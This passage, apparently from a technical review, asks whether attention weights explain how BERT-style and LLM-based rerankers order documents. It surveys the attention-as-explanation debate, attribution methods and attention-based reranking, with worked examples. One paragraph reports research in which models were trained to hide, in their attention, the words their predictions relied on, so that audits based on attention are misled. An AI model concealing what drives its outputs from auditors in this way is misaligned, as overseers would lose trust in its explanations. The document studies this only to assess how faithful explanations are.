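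It could also come from how they calculated NDCG. NDCG needs a grade for each passage, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned ColBERT's scores into grades. If it used the scores themselves, NDCG would be high for almost any order. For example, five passages with scores of 25, 24, 23, 22 and 21 give an NDCG@5 of 0.96 even in reverse order. The paper's figure for a random order, 0.59, assumes only one relevant passage per query, so it wouldn't be a fair comparison in that case.

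In the more useful analysis of individual features, the query's average IDF and length had the most influence on predicted scores, but both are the same for all five passages and can't affect their order by themselves. Lu and colleagues' regression has a term with the same limitation. The features with the most influence on the predicted order were an IDF-weighted measure of word overlap and the total IDF of the matched words. Rarity therefore helps predict the order mainly through matched words, as it would in BM25.

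The 28 per cent is close to the 21 per cent of variation that BM25 explained in MiniLM's scores, and far below the 71 per cent that Lu and colleagues reached with quantities taken from inside that model. The comparison is rough because the models and documents differ, but it fits the idea that rankers count soft matches, which features based on identical words would miss. Sukherman and colleagues expect their features to do worse on collections with less word overlap than MS MARCO. They also warn that good predictions wouldn't show that ColBERT computes these features internally.

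Tests of a ranker's outputs can't settle what its attention does. ColBERT, like MiniLM, favours exact matches, especially of rare words, but it has no attention between the query and the document. Rankings that depend on the word "hypertrophy" could therefore come from either design. The masking tests can't settle the question either, because MiniLM's Matching Heads respond both to identical words and to words of similar meaning. A cross-encoder that ranks well with the query words masked could be using those heads or another mechanism.

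## What has the wider dispute over attention as explanation established?

Tests on a ranker's outputs don't settle what its attention does. Another approach is to look at the weights themselves, highlighting the words with the most attention and treating them as the reasons for the score. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether such highlights explain anything. Most of them studied text classifiers, but several of their arguments also apply to BERT.

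### Faithful or plausible?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output (faithfulness) and how convincing people find it (plausibility). If a ranker puts a page about chair yoga first, an explanation that highlights "yoga" and "chair" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score depended on something else. An explanation that highlights full stops could be faithful even though it is implausible.

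People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, since they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have no connection with the model's reasoning. Anand and colleagues report that a surprising number of papers on explainable search only show people a few example explanations, which at best tests plausibility.

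### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested faithfulness on ten datasets. They mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and give each word a vector that depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and the network predicts from that sum.

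They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of importance. The gradient measure is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out is how much the prediction changes when they delete the word. The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's τ, with ranges covering the different classes in a dataset. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

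| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

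A τ of 0.37 means that two measures rank about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Unimportant words may distort this figure. The average film review has 179 words, which make 15,931 word pairs. If only ten words matter to the prediction, just 45 pairs consist of two words that matter, so τ mostly reflects how the measures order the words in the other pairs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but point out that the same noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two agree considerably better than leave-one-out and attention do, except on the sentence pairs. Noise also can't easily explain why agreement is so much higher in the simpler network.

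### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network as it was. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight, and the LSTM's predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Moving most of the weight to "was" left the probability at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

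They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The main exception was a set of hospital notes used to predict diabetes. A few words in those notes probably indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

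Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same prediction. But an LSTM gives each word a vector that already contains information from its neighbours. Suppose the vectors for "waste" and "was" carry sentiment values of −2.0 and −1.9. Putting all the attention weight on either gives almost the same result, because both vectors contain the evidence from "waste". In that case, the experiment shows that the evidence need not come from the highlighted position, which is still a serious problem for anyone who treats the highlighted word as the evidence.

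*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes an experiment that supports this account. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to give the words in a text more varied vectors. Erasing the vectors that received the most attention changed these networks' decisions more easily than it changed those of ordinary LSTMs.

### How many inputs must go before the decision changes?

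Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the vectors that matter most to the rest of the network, whichever words those vectors came from. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, for example by a question's topic or a review's star rating. They set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, removing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

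Removing the item with the most attention nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. However, the difference was often close to zero, even when the two items' attention weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, at least 84 per cent of test documents in each of the four datasets kept the same decision whichever item was removed.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing those with the highest weights first should change the decision after few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models where the vectors contained context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In many models, the decision changed only after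 most of the items had been removed.

The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the effect on the class the model chose, while an attention weight isn't tied to any class. Even so, attention did much better in models whose vectors contained no context, where it was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better, and decisions changed after far fewer removals. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for networks that process words separately, and it suggests that the mixing of context is a large part of the problem.

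### Can a trained model produce the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. They argue that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights inserted from outside and chosen separately for each text don't belong to any model that could have made the prediction. They add that attention can be "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights doesn't make the original set meaningless.

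"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, the first of which checks whether a task needs attention at all. On news articles, an LSTM with equal weights for every word reached an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. Changing the weights on such a task reveals little about attention, so the paper dropped its news and newsgroup datasets.

Another test measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. Eight LSTMs trained from different random starting values gave similar weights for short film-review sentences, but quite different weights for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. It is therefore less surprising that very different alternative weights can be found for those notes.

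To test whether the weights identify useful words, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them as fixed guides for a simple network that sees each word without its context. They also trained rival LSTMs to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, the loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

Here ŷ is the prediction, α is the set of attention weights, and the subscripts a and b mark the rival and the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, and KL measures the difference between their attention weights. A larger λ rewards the rival more for attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores, with λ set to 0.001 for the rivals.

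| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

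The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, so they identify informative words. The rival model's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. They worked well on the anaemia dataset, but the rival's attention stayed closer to the original's on that dataset.

However, the rivals remained accurate. The one for film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, and its attention weights diverged from the original weights by 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that trained models with very different attention exist. The rival's weights worked poorly in the simple network, presumably because the rival had moved the evidence to other positions before attending to them. Attention weights can therefore be useful to a model even when they are a poor indication of which words are important.

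A rival model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights proves attention unfaithful only if two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg make this assumption explicit. If the rival reasons differently from the original, each set of weights could be faithful to its own model.

### Are the weights unique in long inputs?

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a mathematical analysis, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose three tokens have one-component value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 1, so the head passes the same value to later parts of the model whichever set it uses.

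The general proof works by counting constraints. If the value vectors have d components, an alternative set of weights must satisfy d equations to keep the output the same and one more to add up to 1. With n tokens, that leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so small enough changes in these directions keep every weight positive. In BERT Base, d is 64, so an input of 177 tokens leaves at least 112 such directions in every head.

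*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) disputes how much follows from this. It points out that the proof covers how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them. A head computes its 177 weights from one query vector and the tokens' key vectors, so the weights can't take arbitrary values. With a 64-component query vector, the head can't produce most of the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to weights that no trained model had produced.

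One response to the proof is to remove the part of the weights that can't affect the output, which leaves effective attention. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) go further and reject the formal arguments against attention as incorrect. They propose efficient attention, which isolates the components of the weights that are necessary and sufficient for predicting a model's output. Unlike effective attention, it always consists of positive shares that add up to 1. They tested it on four datasets and claim a causal role for it only in tasks that need context. Because they defend a processed version of the weights, their work doesn't justify reading importance from a raw attention map.

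### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention to tell a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, which is the goal in most of the disputed work. Saliency methods, such as integrated gradients, are designed for that goal. They usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. Attention is easy to extract, but so are gradients, which take one extra line of code and a backward pass.

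They distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Suppose a score is 3x + y, with x = 0.1 and y = 2. The score is three times as sensitive to x, but x contributes only 0.3 to it while y contributes 2. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives saliency, the input's contribution to the score. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure already includes this multiplication, so the distinction doesn't explain why attention disagreed with it.

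Saliency methods have problems too. Deleting a word may change the output because the resulting text is unlike the training data. Some methods give unreliable results, and a list of separate word scores can't describe how words combine. For the query "chair yoga", the word "chair" in a passage may matter only because "yoga" also appears there. Bastings and Filippova accept all this and still consider the role of attention worth studying. They object to using the weights to rank input words.

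### What carries over to BERT?

The first experiments used models in which all information from the input passed through one attention layer just before the prediction. BERT Base has 144 attention heads, so changing the weights of one is a much smaller intervention than changing the weights of an LSTM's only attention layer. If BERT's prediction stays the same, that is therefore weaker evidence that attention doesn't matter. Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention among the designs they didn't test.

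Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the work that followed. Of the 28 works in their overview table, 22 name the models they examined, and only nine of those include a transformer. None has document ranking as its task. Bibal and colleagues say research is still needed on how results for one attention head compare with results for many.

The problem of mixed vectors does carry over to BERT. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much of each token's vector comes from the original token at that position. The median share was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. The original token was the largest single contributor for about 70 per cent of tokens in the last two layers, so linking a position to its word isn't arbitrary. But a last-layer weight on "chair" applies to a vector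 that comes mostly from other tokens. A first-layer weight applies to the word itself, but eleven more layers separate it from the output.

Models can also learn misleading attention. Bastings and Filippova and the 2022 survey report that Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to put little attention on words that their predictions demonstrably relied on. Low attention to a word therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores it, which matters if an auditor wants to rule out, say, the use of a person's sex. Ordinary training doesn't reward models for hiding their reliance on words, so the experiment doesn't show that attention in a normal ranker is misleading.

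The results from text classification may apply less well to pairs of texts. Vashishth and colleagues found that random attention weights hardly affected classification, while equal weights badly damaged translation, which has to relate one text to another, as a cross-encoder does. But the low correlations for questions and sentence pairs in Jain and Wallace's table show that attention can matter in such a task without its weights ranking the words correctly.

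Alternative attention weights that change a model's output only slightly can leave a classifier's decision the same but could still reorder a ranker's results. In the chair yoga example, only 0.06 points separated the first result from the fourth.

### Attention in transformers since 2024

Recent work mostly treats raw weights as raw material for an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names attention rollout as one of two standard methods for transformers. The other, relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through both the attention and the feed-forward parts. Rollout combines the attention matrices A of all layers from 1 to L:

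R = Π (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

I is the identity matrix, which stands for the old vector each token keeps. Suppose [CLS] gives 0.6 of its attention to "yoga" and 0.4 to itself in each of two layers, while "yoga" attends only to itself. Each layer passes 0.3 from "yoga" to [CLS], which keeps 0.7 of what it had. After two layers, the share of "yoga" in [CLS] is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Rollout accounts for mixing between layers, but it assumes that old and new content always count equally. It also ignores the length of the value vectors, so a [SEP] with a large weight and almost no content would still get a large share. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines explanations of medical image classifiers, calls raw attention a partial view of how information flows and says that rollout lacks a theoretical justification.

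Other researchers still see a use for the weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that using them is justified when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", apparently meaning an account of what the model's own components do. It uses the weights to calculate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input tokens according to what each adds to different combinations of the others. *There is More to Attention* (2025) filters attention maps in image models and judges the results on plausibility as well as faithfulness, arguing that faithfulness alone is insufficient.

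*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test, for example by ablation. The patching experiments on MiniLM's Matching Heads follow this order. According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues objected in 2020 that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while holding everything else constant. The patching experiments weaken this objection because path patching holds the other components at their original values, although it usually replaces a head's whole output rather than its weights.

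### What each side concedes

Jain and Wallace accept that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth about a model, that attention may agree with them on the few most important words, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. They also acknowledge that the network's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found. They conclude that attention is a questionable explanation "especially when a complex encoder is used", which is a narrower claim than their title makes.

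On the other side, Wiegreffe and Pinter say their rival models should make anyone cautious about treating attention as the one true, faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention as a plausible explanation, and as evidence that a network has learned something about which words are informative. Serrano and Smith take a similar position. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance and leave open whether it is interpretable in some way other than as a ranking.

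Whether attention counts as explanation remains unsettled in theory. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. Bibal and colleagues distinguish explaining a single decision, which most of the dispute concerns, from explaining a model's general behaviour. They consider attention more successful at the latter, citing the heads in BERT that track grammatical relations.

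Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view for a different kind of explanation, and adds that a check must be able to prove an explanation wrong. By that standard, someone who claims that attention to "yoga" explains a page's rank should first predict how blocking that attention will affect the score, then block it and compare the result with the prediction.

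## Can attention weights explain why one document outranks another?

To explain why one document outranks another, we need to know what raised its score above the other's for the same query. Suppose blocking attention to "yoga" lowers the top page's score by 2 points. If it also lowers the second page's score by 2 points, the order stays the same, so attention to "yoga" doesn't explain why the top page ranks first.

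Anand and colleagues distinguish between explanations of one document's score (pointwise), of a preference between two documents (pairwise) and of a whole ranking (listwise). A heatmap, which shades each word by its attention weight, is pointwise. Comparing two documents' heatmaps may not explain why one outranks the other, because the heatmaps can be identical even when the scores are far apart.

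### Same attention, different scores

In an invented example, a ranker scores the passages "a violin is a string instrument" and "violin hire from £20 a month" for the query "what is a violin". Its last layer has only one head, which for each passage gives 0.6 of [CLS]'s attention to the passage's "violin" and 0.4 to a [SEP] with a value vector of zero. By this layer, the vector for "violin" also contains information from the words around it. The first component of its value vector indicates whether the text is about violins, and the second indicates whether it defines something. The score is the first component of the head's output plus twice the second.

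| Passage | Weight on "violin" | Value vector of "violin" | Head's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.6 | (1, 2) | (0.6, 1.2) | 3.0 |
| Hire advertisement | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |

The difference in scores has two parts:

s₁ − s₂ = (α₁ − α₂) c₁ + α₂ (c₁ − c₂)

Here α is the weight on "violin", and c is the score the passage would get if "violin" had all the weight, which is 5 for the definition and 1 for the advertisement. The first part, due to attention, is 0. The second part, due to the content of the vectors, is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is the whole difference. If the weight in the advertisement rose to 0.9, its score would still be only 0.9, so it would rank below the definition even though its heatmap would be darker.

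### Measuring what each token contributes

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, measured how much information from each token a ranker needs to make its prediction. They used a BERT Large cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO and placed an information bottleneck after one of its layers. Vast and colleagues later used a bottleneck to restrict attention weights, but this one restricts the token vectors. For each component x of a token's vector, it passes on

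t = μx + (1 − μ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as x usually has. If μ is 1, the component passes through unchanged, and if μ is 0, only noise does. The method learns the values of μ separately for each query and passage by minimising

loss = prediction error + β × information kept

A larger β replaces more of the input with noise. A token's attribution is the information left in its vector, summed over all components. A component one standard deviation above its mean contributes 0 when μ is 0, 0.44 when μ is 0.5, and 2.21 when μ is 0.9.

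To check the attributions, Jiang and colleagues removed the tokens with the highest values, starting with the top 11 per cent, and measured how far the predicted probability of relevance fell. They tested all 6,980 development queries and always kept the special tokens. They compared the bottleneck with integrated gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the ranker's outputs on altered copies of the input.

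| How the removed tokens were chosen | Average drop in probability |
|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.565 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.265 |
| At random | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.043 |

LIME did worse than random choice, perhaps because it needs a lot of memory to work well. This result is a reason for caution in explainable search, because EXS, a search system that Anand and colleagues describe, uses LIME to show why one document ranks above another.

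The test doesn't include attention weights, so it can't show directly that the bottleneck is a better guide than attention. The removed tokens also seem to include query words, and losing those would lower the score of almost any relevant passage. A method could therefore do well by ranking query words highly, even if it revealed little about the passage.

### Exact matches and sentence order

Jiang and colleagues then examined the top 50 passages that BERT returned for each of 105 queries. For each query-passage pair, they took the 20 tokens with the highest attributions and measured the overlap between those from the query and those from the passage. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. If the important tokens are "what" and "violin" in the query and "violin", "string" and "instrument" in the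 passage, the index is 1/4.

The average overlap fell almost steadily from the first passage to the fiftieth, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between position and overlap. Using all tokens instead of the top 20 gave a correlation of −0.71. Jiang and colleagues conclude that exact matches are still important in BERT's rankings, as they are in BM25's. However, the −0.98 comes from averages at each of the 50 positions, and averaging removes most of the variation between queries. For a single query, a passage with more matches may often rank below one with fewer.

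Related words also had high attributions. For a question about how much the NRA gave to Congress, these words included "much" in the query and "million" and the dollar sign in the passage.

In one direct test of document order, they removed the tokens with the lowest attributions from the top passage until its score fell below that of the second. This took 18.5 tokens on average, or 22.5 per cent of the passage. When they also removed tokens from the query, it took only 8.9. They don't report how many tokens it would take if they were chosen at random, so the test doesn't show how much the attributions helped in choosing which tokens to remove.

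Some tokens with low attributions also matter to the ranking. When Jiang and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the tokens from every passage, MRR fell from 0.411 to an average of 0.311, with a best result of 0.392.

Swapping the first two sentences of each passage, without changing any words, lowered MRR from 0.411 to 0.362, and reversing the order of all the sentences lowered it to 0.332. The ranker seems to favour passages that put important information at the start. Two passages with the same words can therefore get different ranks, which a list of important words can't explain.

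This preference may cause some errors. In 63.8 per cent of cases where irrelevant passages outranked the relevant one, query words tended to appear earlier in the irrelevant passages. Jiang and colleagues present this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

### When does [CLS] collect the evidence?

Jiang and colleagues placed the bottleneck after each of the 24 layers in turn to see how the role of [CLS] changes with depth, using 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs. The attribution of [CLS] fell over the first seven layers, fluctuated until layer 16, and then rose to a peak in layer 24. The attribution of [SEP] generally rose until layer 16 and then fell.

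Clark et al. and Kovaleva et al. found a different pattern in attention weights, with [CLS] receiving the most attention in early layers and [SEP] in later ones. Reading these weights as importance would imply that [CLS] matters most long before it gathers most of its evidence. Jiang et al. see no contradiction, because attention and attribution measure different things. The models also differ, since the two attention studies used BERT Base with no training on ranking.

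The layer 24 peak is partly due to the ranker computing the score from [CLS] alone. The rise between layers 16 and 23 is better evidence. Vast and colleagues found a similarly late change in BERT Large.

The attribution of [SEP] is harder to interpret, because Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] conveys no relevance information. The two results could both be right if heads use [SEP] as an attention sink. Adding noise to its vector would then change how much attention [SEP] draws, and so how much the other tokens get. The bottleneck would have to preserve the vector even if it contained nothing about the passage.

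### Whole maps or selected heads?

There is strong evidence against using a map of all the attention to explain a ranking. In Zhan and colleagues' study, attention reportedly looked much the same for relevant and irrelevant query-document pairs. In Lu and colleagues' tests, attention apparently rose while the score fell, so more attention does not necessarily mean a higher rank.

Attention weights are better evidence when they come from individual heads whose role researchers have tested by changing the heads' output. Lu and colleagues ablated MiniLM's Matching Heads, for example, so a large weight in one of these heads is reasonable evidence of a match that MiniLM can use. But the ablation doesn't show that a particular match decided the order of two ordinary documents.

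Vast and colleagues' attributions are closer to a pairwise explanation. Instead of explaining one score, they explain

p = σ(z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the ranker's raw scores for a relevant and an irrelevant passage, and σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. For the two violin passages, p is σ(2.4), or 0.92. A component that adds the same amount to both scores leaves p unchanged. Vast and colleagues averaged the results over many queries to find components that matter in general, but the same calculation could be applied to a single pair.

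Heads that matter on one collection may not matter on another. In the BERT Base and BERT Large rankers, almost no components were among the most important 1 per cent on all six collections from outside MS MARCO. MiniLM's most important components were more consistent across collections. Someone who selects heads on MS MARCO to explain rankings of financial documents should therefore recheck the selection on those documents, especially with the larger models.

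### Rerankers that use attention as the score

Some rerankers built on large language models use attention weights directly as relevance scores. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, introduced one such method, in-context re-ranking. (This is not the Chen who patched TAS-B.) They put all the candidate documents into one prompt, followed by the query, and calculate the score of document d as

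s(d, q) = (1 / |q|) Σ α

The sum covers the weights from every query token to every document token, in all heads and layers, and |q| is the number of query tokens. The model doesn't need to be trained on ranking or to generate text.

The raw scores favour documents at the beginning and end of the prompt. In an example that Chen and colleagues show, attention also favours titles, names and punctuation. To correct for this, they run the model again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtract the result:

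corrected score = s(d, q) − s(d, "N/A")

Suppose the violin definition has a raw score of 0.30 and the hire advertisement 0.35. With "N/A" as the query, they score 0.10 and 0.25. Subtracting these from the raw scores gives corrected scores of 0.20 and 0.10, so the definition now outranks the advertisement. In practice, Chen and colleagues do the subtraction for each token and discard tokens whose corrected scores are unusually low.

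Without the correction, NDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) fell from 38.1 to 28.8 on a finance collection and from 76.1 to 71.3 on a collection of scientific claims. A large part of the raw attention evidently has little to do with the query.

Chen and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 8B to rerank BM25's top 100 documents on 11 test sets. Their method averaged an NDCG@10 of 49.1, compared with 40.1 for BM25 and 48.6 for RankGPT, which prompts the same model to write out the ranking. The method scored lower than RankGPT on a collection of encyclopedia entries (35.3 against 41.4). They attribute much of this gap to irrelevant entries that share many words with the query.

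### Choosing the heads

Adding up attention from all the heads includes many that have little to do with relevance. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention each head gives from the query to documents known to be relevant. Using 128 example questions, they kept the best 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 1,000 heads. Average NDCG@10 on 11 BEIR collections was 49.7 with these 16 heads and 48.5 with all heads. A MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO scored 48.0.

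A head can give a relevant document a lot of attention and still be a poor guide, if it gives similar documents almost as much. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore scored each head by how well it separates the relevant document from the others:

head score = exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t))

Here s⁺ is the attention to the relevant document, s⁻ is the attention to each irrelevant one, and t controls how strongly the difference between them affects the score. Suppose one head gives the relevant document 0.50 and an irrelevant one 0.45, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Zhang and colleagues' method selects the first head. With t at 0.1, the contrastive scores are 0.62 and 0.92, so Tran and colleagues' method selects the second.

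They selected eight heads in each model using 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 similar but irrelevant ones. The table gives average NDCG@10 on 15 BEIR collections. They reranked the top 40 documents from a first-stage search system, which scored 49.1 on its own.

| Model | All heads | Heads with most attention to relevant documents | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
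| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The contrastive heads did best in all four models, but they didn't always improve on the original order. On a collection of duplicate questions from Quora, the first-stage system scored 86.7. Reranking with Qwen3 lowered this to 71.3 using all heads, 61.0 using Zhang and colleagues' selection and 81.2 using the contrastive heads. Many of the wrong answers closely resemble the right one, so attention to the right one is weak evidence that it should rank first.

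Document length is another source of error, because a longer document can collect a larger share of each query token's attention. Chen and colleagues argue that longer documents gain no advantage because each query token's weights add up to 1, but that fixes only the total, which documents can share unequally. Tran and colleagues tested over 4,000 cases where the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all of Llama's heads and no correction, the relevant document scored higher than the longest irrelevant one in 31 per cent of cases. The "N/A" correction raised this to 59 per cent, and contrastive heads with the correction reached 69 per cent.

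*ReAttn* addresses the bias towards shared words by multiplying the attention on each query word by a measure of its rarity among the candidates:

w = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) / ln(N + 1)

N is the number of candidates and n is the number that contain the word. If 9 of 99 candidates contain "violin", w is 0.5. If all 99 do, w is 0 and the word no longer affects the order. With Zhang and colleagues' heads, this weighting and an adjustment for concentrated attention together raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 50.0 to 50.9. The gain is small, but it suggests that raw attention weights give common query words too much influence.

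Other recent methods change which attention they use. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) selects heads for each query, because the useful heads can differ between queries. *Re³Rank* (2026) uses attention from the model's written reasoning instead of from the question, because the question may not contain enough information to locate the evidence.

### Why good predictions are not yet explanations

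In these rerankers, the score is a sum of attention weights, so a heatmap of the corrected weights shows exactly how much each token added to the score. It doesn't show why the model attended to those tokens, or whether the model would rely on them when answering a question.

*HeadRank* (2026) cites Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, as empirical support for the premise that attention weights encode relevance. That overstates their results, since neither pair studied document ranking. The rerankers' own results support the premise better, but they show only that attention predicts relevance.

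Even randomly chosen heads can find relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 random heads of Llama 3.1 8B on a search through long chat histories. These heads placed 59.8 per cent of the relevant passages in the top five, slightly more than BM25's 57.5 per cent, while the selected heads placed 85.6 per cent there. A head's weights can therefore carry some information about relevance even if the head has no special role in finding relevant text.

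Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence because they disabled attention heads and measured the effect. Without the 32 highest-scoring heads, Llama almost completely failed to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Disabling 32 heads chosen by an older method reduced its performance much less. The selected heads therefore matter for finding information, but this test doesn't show which words in a document determine its rank. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the heads work.

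Tran and colleagues report that reranking quality hardly changed when they removed the last half of a model's layers. This shows that the reranker can use less computation, but not that the model's answers depend only on the earlier layers. The contrastive heads are mostly in the middle layers, and removing later layers can't change attention weights that the model has already computed.

These findings apply only partly to BERT. In-context re-ranking puts all the documents in one prompt, so attention is divided among them. A cross-encoder processes each document in a separate run, and the weights add up to 1 in every run, even when the document is irrelevant. So a weight of 0.6 in one run is not directly comparable with 0.6 in another.

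In these generative models, the query comes last, so it can attend to the documents but they can't attend to it. In a BERT cross-encoder, attention runs both ways, and the score comes from the final [CLS] vector. A head whose attention predicts relevance in Llama adds directly to the reranker's score, but a similar head in BERT might have little effect on [CLS]. The "N/A" correction and the contrastive choice of heads are worth trying on BERT, but without testing we can't know whether they would make its heatmaps more faithful.

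### What can a practitioner infer from a heatmap?

A raw heatmap shows where the selected heads' attention weight falls, but the shaded words may not have raised the score, and the unshaded words may still have affected it.

A heatmap can still suggest what to test. It is best to start with heads that an intervention has linked to the score, in the same model and on similar documents. In MiniLM, these would be the Matching Heads. The practitioner can then compare the two documents, predict which word accounts for the gap between their scores, and change that word to see how the gap changes.

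For the query "can you do yoga from a chair", the page of yoga poses scored 9.37 and the guide to yoga ball chairs scored 9.31. Suppose replacing "chair" with a neutral word lowers the scores to 7.37 and 7.31. The word would then affect both scores equally and explain none of the 0.06 gap between them. Now suppose replacing "poses" lowers the first page's score to 9.20, while the guide stays at 9.31 because it doesn't contain that word. The guide would then rank higher, which would be evidence that "poses" helped put the first page ahead.

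Testing one replacement word isn't enough, because it may lower the score just by making the sentence odd. The evidence would be stronger if the test used several different replacements and compared the results with replacing other words in the same page. Without such a test, a search engine that shows users a heatmap should say that it shows the model's attention, not the reasons for the ranking.
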